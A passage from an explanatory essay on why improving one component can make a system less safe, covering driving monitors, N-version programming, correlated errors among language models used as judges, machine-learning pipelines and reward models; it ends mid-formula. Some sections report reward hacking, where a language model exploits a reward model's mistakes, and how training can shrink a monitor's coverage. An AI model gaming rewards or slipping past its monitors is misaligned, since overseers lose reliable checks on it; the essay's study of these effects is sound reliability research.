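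Engineers often estimate coverage by fault injection, which means putting faults into a system on purpose and counting how many its defences catch. Popov and Strigini argue that whether the result carries over to real use depends on the faults. To test a computer against cosmic rays, for example, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. This makes faults more frequent without changing their kinds, as long as the system deals with each fault before the next one arrives. Every p_k then rises by the same factor, and c stays the same.

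Software bugs are different, because the bugs a tester inserts may not resemble the ones already there. Coverage of the inserted bugs could be far from coverage of the real ones, and a comparison of several products could even rank them in the wrong order. Retraining a neural network seems closer to this case than to the radiation test, because there is no apparent reason to expect retraining to reduce every kind of mistake by the same factor.

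### A simulated car that learned to drive better

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether a reversal would appear in practice. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained a neural network to control a car by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. They saved a version of the controller at each of five stages of training, labelled C1 to C5.

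The monitor stayed the same throughout. It was a program that used no machine learning and relied on lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light. It estimated how fast the car was approaching an object ahead from two successive scans, and braked if the car was getting too close to stop in time.

The researchers chose 150 starting points and gave each a route through 15 other places in the simulated town. They combined each route with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. The easiest level, h0, had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. Level h1 doubled the pedestrians, h2 doubled the vehicles, and h3 doubled both.

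Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, to test it on exactly the crashes that the controller had caused. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, and counted a success if the car avoided the collision. If the monitor could have braked at any time, a false alarm might have slowed the car early on, so that it never met the original hazard.

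C5 was the best controller on its own at every traffic level, and C2 was the second best. The table compares them, with crashes given per kilometre:

| Traffic | Controller alone, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Whole vehicle, C2 → C5 | Change for vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| h1 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| h2 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
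| h3 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

At level h2, the controller alone crashed 26% less often after the extra training, but the whole vehicle crashed 18% more often. The vehicle would have been at least as safe as before if coverage had stayed above about 66%, but coverage fell to 60%.

Multiplying the figures shows that, with C2 at level h2, the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre and missed 0.17. With C5, it prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20. So the controller had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, but had also begun to cause more of the crashes that the monitor could not prevent. Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so the nature of the additional ones is unclear. Some may have happened because C5 got further along its routes and met situations that C2 never reached.

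Averaged over the four levels, the vehicle's crash rate rose by 13%, from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Someone who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still applied to C5 would have predicted a fall of about 31%, to 0.107, which is 39% below the actual rate.

Two other stages, C3 and C4, came between C2 and C5, but both crashed more often than C2 when driving alone, at every traffic level. A developer who released a new controller only when it beat the current one would have rejected them and replaced C2 with C5.

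### What the experiment can support

Training did make the vehicle safer overall. Its average crash rate was about a third lower with C5 than with C1, and C5 also did better than C4 at every level. The five controllers form ten pairs, which gives 40 comparisons across the four levels. In 34 of them, the controller that was safer alone also made the vehicle safer. Four of the six exceptions are between C2 and C5, and the differences in the other two are small.

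Chance could explain part of the result. Each level had 600 scenarios, and a run could contain at most one crash, so the rise at level h2 is based on at most 150 missed crashes with C2 and 240 with C5. With numbers that small, chance could easily shift the comparison by 10%. But the vehicle did worse with C5 at all four levels, and coverage fell by far more than chance is likely to explain.

It is harder to know how far the result applies to real cars. The car in this study was extremely immature, and even C5 crashed every two to three and a half kilometres without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose such a car so that they would have plenty of crashes to count. They studied one training run and saved only five stages, which is too little to estimate how often reversals happen. They also counted every crash equally, whether the car brushed a fence at low speed or hit a group of pedestrians.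 They offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not as evidence that reversals are common or rare. That seems right, and the effect's existence is enough to rule out a safety argument that treats coverage as fixed.

The monitor in the experiment also could not cause a crash, because the researchers ignored every alarm until the last two seconds. A real monitor can brake for no reason and cause another vehicle to hit the car from behind. If the monitor causes accidents at a rate m, the total becomes p(1 − c) + m. The monitor raised false alarms in up to 1% of the moments when the car was safe. The simulator ran at ten frames a second, so if each frame counts separately, that is up to about six false alarms a minute.

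Improving the controller could also increase m. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard. The car could then become less safe even if the monitor's coverage stayed the same.

Evidence from robotics suggests that interventions can do a lot of harm. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots whose movements AI models control, in 15 combinations of a monitor and a test setting. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks against five common criteria, which are based on how well and how early a monitor detects failure. Yet acting on the alarms did not give better results than never intervening in any of the 15 combinations, and it beat raising the same number of alarms at random in only five. Changing what the robot did after an alarm could improve the outcome with the same monitor, so the value of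 detecting a failure also depends on the response.

Terrosi and colleagues also did not test what would happen if developers penalised the controller during training whenever it set off the monitor's alarm. The controller would learn to avoid the hazards the monitor detects, but nothing would train it to avoid the ones the monitor misses. This could make the vehicle safer but reduce the monitor's coverage faster than ordinary training does.

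### Evidence since 2022

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the driving experiment. Later work supports the claim that coverage falls as a component improves, but offers much less evidence of full reversals.

Popov and Strigini returned to self-driving cars in 2025, working with colleagues at Intel. Their mathematical model uses a single failure rate for the driving software and its monitor together, rather than multiplying a failure rate by a separate coverage figure. Raising that joint rate tenfold increased the chance of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving from well below 1% to more than 3%. The model assumes values for the joint rate, so it cannot show whether better driving software would raise or lower it.

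The closest evidence on coverage comes from language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge whether the answers were correct. The models were less likely to catch a wrong answer when a stronger model had written it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's wrong answers did not simply come from harder problems.

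This seems to be because the models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, made arithmetic errors or failed to give a final answer. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers were well organised.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in advanced mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions by all three models, and each was best at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

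These are failures of accuracy rather than safety, since a wrong answer to a maths problem harms nobody by itself, but the reversal condition is the same. When coverage falls from 68% to 17%, the share of errors that get through rises about 2.6 times, from 32% to 83%. On the problems in that comparison, more wrong answers would get through with the stronger model unless it made fewer than about 39% as many errors as the weaker one.

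In the pair of models that Zhou and colleagues describe in most detail, the larger model stayed ahead after checking, but its lead shrank by about three quarters. Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B on 181 fairly easy maths problems. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the lead was 2.5 points.

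## Improved components that come to fail on the same cases

A checker can miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. The same problem can affect any two components that do the same job, such as two programs that can each shut down a reactor. The reactor is in danger only when both programs fail at once, but these joint failures can become more common even as each program improves.

If the programs fail with probabilities P(A) and P(B), then

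P(both fail) = P(A)·P(B) + Cov(A, B).

If two components fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same case is the product of their failure rates. The covariance of their failures is the actual probability that both fail minus this product, so it is positive when they fail together more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two programs each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous inputs, including 10 that both miss. The share missed by both is 0.01, which equals the product of their failure probabilities, P(A)·P(B), so the covariance is 0. New versions miss only 50 inputs each, but now both miss 20 of the same ones. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 2.5 inputs, so the covariance is 0.020 − 0.0025 = 0.0175. Twice as many dangerous inputs now get past the pair, even though each program misses half as many.

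As with a monitor that loses coverage, the number of errors fell, but the share that got through grew by a larger factor. Joint failures cannot outnumber the failures of either program, so if either new program had missed fewer than 10 inputs, the pair could not have become worse than before, however much their failures overlapped.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs tend to fail together even if their authors never meet. In their model, each case x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program fails on it if someone picks the program at random from all those that a team might have written. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this gives

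P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than they would by chance. When one program fails, the case is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The effect can be large. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, work through an example with five possible cases. A random program fails 0.58% of the time, and two random programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

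In the model, pairs can also become less reliable when individual programs become more reliable. Suppose that 90% of cases are easy, with a difficulty of 0.1, and the rest are hard, with a difficulty of 0.3. A program fails on 12% of cases and a pair on 1.8%. A new programming method lowers the difficulty of easy cases to 0.01 but raises that of hard ones to 0.5. Programs now fail on 5.9% of cases, but pairs fail on 2.5%. If the hard cases had stayed at 0.3, the pair's failure rate would have halved. In this model, pairs can get worse only if some cases become harder.

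Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, for which different cases may be difficult. The variance then becomes a covariance between the difficulty of cases under one method and their difficulty under the other. This covariance can be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

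Suppose half of a reactor's emergencies begin with a rise in temperature and half with a loss of pressure. One method produces programs that fail on 11% of temperature emergencies and 1% of pressure ones, and another method does the opposite. Each program fails in 6% of emergencies, but both fail in only 0.11%. The operator replaces both methods with better ones, whose programs each fail on 1% of temperature emergencies and 9% of pressure ones. Each program now fails in 5% of emergencies, but both fail in 0.41%, almost four times as often.

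Littlewood and colleagues point out that the two best methods can make a worse pair than two inferior methods that differ more from each other. They add that choosing a very different method can also be a mistake, because it may be so unreliable that it makes the pair worse. They doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

Ordinary debugging can also make programs more alike. Developers sometimes run two programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) considered the worst case, in which programs that fail together always give the same wrong output. The comparison then reveals only the cases where one program fails and the other is correct. Developers fix those failures until the two programs fail on exactly the same cases. Each program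 is better, but the pair is exactly as safe as it was at the start. It can become less safe only if the fixes introduce new faults.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Its advocates expected the programs to fail more or less independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

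Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and gave every finished program its own acceptance test of 200 random cases, because a shared test might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran each program on a million more cases and compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

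The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 cases where program 8, from Virginia, failed, although less than one joint failure would be expected by chance.

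Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

The published counts also contain reversals, although Knight and Leveson were not looking for any. Program 22 was the least reliable program, failing on 9,656 of the million cases. A system that combined it with program 8, and failed only when both programs failed, would have failed on 36 cases. Program 25 failed on only 97 cases, but program 8 failed on 94 of those. Replacing program 22 with program 25 would therefore have made one component about 100 times as reliable, but the system would have failed more than two and a half times as often.

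Most replacements would have helped or made no difference. There are 900 ways to pair one of the six Virginia programs that failed at least once with an Irvine program and then replace the Irvine program with a better one. Joint failures increase in 87 of them, often by only a few cases. Different people wrote these programs, so they were not successive versions of one program. The researchers also counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure, even if the launch decision was right. The data therefore show that a much better component can make joint failures more common, but not that anyone would have been hurt.

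The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing. They said their own experiment had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted faults in the code but had never tested whether failures were independent. Two programs can fail on the same case because of different faults. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion as theirs, with one of the critics on its team.

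Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. They rejected calculating a system's reliability as if its programs failed independently, but they never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work. In their data, groups of three programs that voted failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about an eighteenth of the rate for single programs. Butler and Finelli went further than Knight and Leveson in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

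### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost was always a major objection to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the extra versions will add less protection than the same number of versions that fail independently.

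Measuring this takes some care, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an earlier measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares this with the share to expect by chance from their accuracies. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. The measure is

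κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

so it is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always match. Their own version, CAPA, also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that copies and close relatives would not distort the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

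*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question they both get wrong. Across pairs of 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Across pairs of 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

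Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy give the same answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. This rises to about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding rise on the second leaderboard is about five percentage points.

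### When one model judges another

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, in which the judge answers each question itself and marks the other model's answer correct if the two match. The judge therefore accepts exactly the errors the two models share. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some especially overrated models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves.

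Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded written answers without an answer key. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held for all nine after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

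*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether judges built in different ways make different mistakes. It studied Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. It compared both with three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

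On 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Stronger language models from the same companies repeated almost as many of Jev's errors. Not all of these errors were clear mistakes, though. Where several people had rated the same item, most of Jev's confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about.

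The overlap reduced the value of a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev or the Decider kept its confident verdicts and passed the rest to one of the original three language models. Even when they chose the cut-off with hindsight, the combination was never more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. This shows that the second judge added little, but not that better judges made the system worse.

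### Whether shared errors outweigh better accuracy

None of these studies of language models shows a reversal. To find one, researchers would have to count joint errors before and after an improvement, because a rise in similarity is not enough. On Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard, the rise from 60% to 74% means a judge would accept about 22% more of the errors on questions both models get wrong. But it would still accept fewer errors in total if the number of such questions fell by more than about 18%.

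How easily similarity can cause a reversal depends on how common errors are. If two models have the same error rate p, error consistency converts directly into joint errors:

P(both wrong) = p² + κ·p(1 − p).

Suppose two models each get 40% of questions wrong and κ is 0.2, so both are wrong on about 21%. If each model's error rate falls to 20%, the pair cannot do worse than before, even if the two models make identical errors. If the error rates instead fall from 2% to 1%, joint errors become more common when κ rises from 0.2 to above about 0.43. The results on hard exam questions, where models make many mistakes, are therefore weak evidence about safeguards that rarely fail, where a reversal is more plausible.

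A group can also do worse because all its members adopt the same, more accurate tool. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen in hiring, using a model of algorithmic monoculture. Suppose two firms choose in turn from three applicants, one of whom is excellent, and a coin toss decides which firm goes first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. If the first firm makes a mistake, the second firm's recruiter independently judges the two remaining applicants and picks the excellent one 72.5% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 89%.

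An algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 65% of the time, second 22% and last 13%, so it is better than either recruiter. But if both firms use it, the second firm to hire takes the algorithm's second choice, and the chance that one of them gets the excellent applicant falls to 65% + 22% = 87%. Neither firm gains by going back to its recruiter, because each has a 43.5% chance of getting the excellent applicant when both use the algorithm, and would have 42.7% if it alone switched back. As with the drivers in Braess's example, each firm's best choice makes the outcome worse for the two together.

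Kim and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated job market, using real CVs and job descriptions that they had scored by hand. Among the markets where firms used language models, the strongest applicants were least likely to find jobs when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. But firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection did, but in that comparison their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

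## Machine-learning pipelines whose later stages get worse

The models in a machine-learning pipeline do different jobs in sequence, with later models using the output of earlier ones. In a self-driving car, one model may estimate how far away everything is, and a second may use those distances to find pedestrians. A model is upstream of the models that use its output, and they are downstream of it.

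When an upstream model becomes more accurate, the models downstream can become less accurate, sometimes even after developers retrain them. For example, more accurate distance estimates often make pedestrians easier to find, but not always.

### Why a learned model has no contract

Programmers build large programs from modules, each with a specification. A sorting module, for example, takes a list and returns the same items in order. A programmer can replace it with a faster one without changing the rest of the program, because the rest relies only on the specification.

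Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot write the desired behaviour as a program. Developers can measure how often the model is wrong, but they have never specified what kinds of errors it should make. A downstream model that trains on its outputs adjusts to its errors, much as people learn when to distrust a model they use.

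Suppose a model estimates the temperature inside a vaccine refrigerator and always reads 3 degrees too high. The vaccine spoils above 8 degrees, so a second model, trained on records of spoiled vaccine, learns to sound an alarm at readings above 11. If someone then corrects only the first model, a refrigerator at 10 degrees reads 10, and the alarm stays silent while the vaccine spoils.

Sculley and colleagues at Google call this problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They say it can build up when a team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then adds a correction to the correction. Eventually, improving any one of the models makes the whole system less accurate, which they call an "improvement deadlock". The owners of the first model may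 not know that other teams use its output.

One remedy is to keep downstream users on a frozen copy of the upstream model until someone has checked the new version, although the copy gradually goes out of date. Sculley and colleagues write from experience and do not measure how often improvements make later stages worse.

### Correcting one stage of a captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured this in a system that captions photographs (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2017). The first model lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which never sees the picture, turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a third model picks the caption that fits best.

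The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one stage, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers rate the final captions. This let them test an improvement before anyone had built it. The results for 1,000 pictures were:

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
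| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities slightly reduced the number of good captions, whether or not the workers had also corrected the objects. The language model had learned which sentences are likely, and it did poorly with accurate words for an unusual scene. For example, the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and described a person instead.

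The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is only seven pictures and could easily be chance, but ratings of the captions' language and common sense also fell, which fits the explanation. Most corrections helped, and correcting everything helped most. Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the language model on the corrected lists. If they had, it might have learned to use them, just as the vaccine alarm would have learned the right limit from the corrected thermometer.

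### What retraining cannot repair

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the problem can persist after retraining. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves an upstream model on its own fixed test but makes at least one downstream model worse on its fixed test, even after developers retrain every downstream model on the new outputs. The downstream model's loss of accuracy counts as a reversal only if it also makes the whole system less safe.

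The definition assumes that developers train the models separately. Training them together could sometimes avoid the problem, but it is often impractical. Some models may come from an outside supplier, for example, and one upstream model may have hundreds of downstream users who need different things from it.

To find out what can go wrong, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into parts. Write L for its error after training, and L* for the lowest error that any system could achieve. Write L_v for the lowest error that any downstream model could achieve using the outputs of upstream model v. Finally, write L_vH for the lowest error among the downstream models that the developers' method can produce, such as those that separate two classes with a straight line. Then

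L − L* = (L_v − L*) + (L_vH − L_v) + (L − L_vH).

The terms on the right cancel, so the equation always holds. The three brackets are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. L* does not change, so if the downstream model gets worse, at least one bracket must have grown.

**Upstream error** grows when the new upstream model discards information that the downstream model needs. Suppose one model learns to tell cats from dogs, and a second model uses the first model's description of each picture to identify each dog's breed. The first model might improve by describing all dogs the same way. It would then separate cats from dogs very well, but no downstream model could recover the breed.

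**Approximation error** grows when the information is available but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Suppose that freezing also spoils the vaccine. Of 100 refrigerators, 80 are at 5 degrees, 10 are at 12 and 10 are at −2. The old temperature model reads the first 90 correctly but reads the frozen ones as 14 degrees, so an alarm with a single cut-off at 8 degrees catches all 20 bad refrigerators. A new model reads every temperature correctly, and no single cut-off can then separate the good refrigerators from both the warm and the frozen ones. Retraining the alarm does not help, because it can learn only one cut-off.

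**Estimation error** grows when the downstream model could use the better outputs but has too few examples to learn how. Suppose the developers let the alarm learn two cut-offs and train it on six refrigerators chosen at random. With the old temperature model, the alarm can learn where to sound from one bad refrigerator of either kind, and six examples include at least one about 74% of the time. With the new model, it needs examples of both kinds, which six refrigerators provide only 20% of the time. Fifty would provide them 99% of the time, so more data could solve the problem.

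### Errors that cancel out

A downstream model that uses two upstream models can also lose accuracy because their errors no longer cancel. Suppose a car estimates the time until it hits the vehicle ahead by dividing the distance by the closing speed. In dry weather both estimates are right, but in rain both are 20% too low. If the vehicle is 40 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres a second, the car in the rain estimates 32 metres and 16 metres a second. It still gets the correct answer of 2 seconds because the errors cancel.

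Engineers then correct the distance model. In the rain, the car now estimates a distance of 40 metres and a speed of 16 metres a second, so it calculates that it has 2.5 seconds, which is half a second more than it really has.

Retraining the model that combines the two estimates cannot fully solve this. Estimates of 40 metres and 16 metres a second could mean a dry road with 2.5 seconds left or a wet one with 2 seconds left, and the model cannot distinguish these cases from the estimates alone. Before the correction, any pair of estimates implied the same time in wet and dry weather. The engineers would have to correct the speed model as well, or give the combining model an input that indicates rain.

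Wu and colleagues call the extra error the upstream compatibility error, because the best version of one upstream model depends on the other. This error can also grow if a new model improves by becoming a copy of the other, because the downstream model then loses a second, independent source of information. Sculley and colleagues had already warned of errors shared between models in systems that combine several models' predictions.

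### Better distances and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that finds cars and pedestrians using two cameras mounted side by side. The upstream model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. A point's distance is a constant divided by its disparity, so nearby objects shift more.

They trained one version of the upstream model to minimise errors in distance and a second to minimise errors in disparity. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the outputs of each version.

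The table gives the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. For the 3D score, the detector must place a box around the object in space. The overhead score ignores height.

| Detector | 3D score | Overhead score | 3D score with true disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 → 38.75 | 50.34 → 49.30 | 68.06 |
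| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 → 32.78 | 43.79 → 42.77 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 → 27.64 | 38.51 → 31.47 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 → 43.10 | 50.49 → 48.29 | 62.16 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. The car detectors probably got worse because the new upstream model was less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres, but rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond that.

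A small error in disparity matters much more at long range. Suppose distance in metres is 400 divided by disparity in pixels. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a model that estimates 39 places it about a quarter of a metre too far away. An object 40 metres away has a disparity of 10, and a model that estimates 9 places it 4.4 metres too far away. An average of disparity errors counts these two mistakes equally. The new model was therefore better by a measure that did not reflect what the car detectors needed, and it might not have looked like an improvement if the researchers had scored it on distance.

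This explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the researchers tested the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But they had trained those detectors on pedestrians at every distance, and the data for distant pedestrians had become noisier. This probably made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

Wu and colleagues checked this by training the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. The new upstream model now helped. Point-RCNN's 3D score rose from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. Point-RCNN only returned to about its original score, which was 34.42 with the old upstream model and the full training data, while Frustum PointNet finished about three points above its original score.

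Most of the losses were small. The car detectors lost about one point, while replacing the estimated disparities with true ones would have raised their scores by more than 20 points. The paper gives a single score for each combination, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance in training. Point-RCNN's loss of almost seven points on pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance.

The experiment also measured accuracy rather than accidents. A detector can lose points for drawing a box slightly out of place around a car it has found, an error that a driving program might handle well. Missing a pedestrian is far more dangerous, but the scores do not distinguish between the two errors.

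### Chains of language models and stages of training

Many pipelines now consist of language models that pass text to one another. *QUIVER* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how disturbances spread through these pipelines, argues that testing each stage on selected inputs does not predict its behavior in use, because the previous stage may send it different inputs.

*AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a pipeline that designs optical chips. The researchers tried assigning each step to the language model that had scored best at it. Only the first step, picking out the relevant details of the request, improved. The whole pipeline succeeded no more often, and the step that chooses components did worse than when any single model handled every step. One suggested cause is that the models used different names for the same parts and settings.

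Developers also train language models in stages, first on an enormous amount of general text and then on a much smaller set of examples that teaches the model to follow instructions, which is called fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that extending the first stage can make a model perform worse after the second. After fine-tuning, a version of the small model OLMo-1B that had trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than one that had trained on 2.3 trillion. The longer training had made the model more sensitive to any later change.

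### Reward models that score better and teach worse

In another common training stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks answers as people do.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models that were between 44% and 77% accurate. Reward models of moderate accuracy, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best results for relevance, factuality and completeness alike.

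Chen and colleagues' result is weak evidence on its own, because they used one set of questions and one reward model design, and graded the results with other reward models. The model that graded relevance was 69.6% accurate, barely more accurate than the best reward model they tested, at 69%.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a more convincing explanation of why a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. If a language model writes good and bad answers equally often, a reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but it provides almost no training signal.

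The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model currently writes. It is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least

constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3).

With the first reward model, this minimum is about 12 times as long. Multiplying all of that model's scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example. Multiplying would not help if a reward model already used its whole range of scores, but used most of that range to separate answers that the language model hardly ever writes.

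To test the theory, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using a separate high-quality reward model's scores as a stand-in for true human preferences. They made a perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the gaps between these true scores without changing their order. The language model improved significantly more slowly with this reward model than with others that ranked 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the training data, improvement in the true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

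However, a reward model can slow training without making the language model worse. In longer training runs, progress with the less accurate reward models stopped sooner and could reverse, because the language model had learned to exploit their mistakes, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. An average of variance and accuracy predicted early improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

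Razin and colleagues also found that different language models learned best from different reward models, because a reward model may clearly distinguish between one model's usual answers but barely distinguish between another's. A reward model's usefulness, like a monitor's coverage, therefore depends on what it is paired with.

In 2026, some of the same researchers showed that certain scoring mistakes can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified model in which training raises the score behind each answer's probability at a rate of

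π(y) × (r(y) − average reward),

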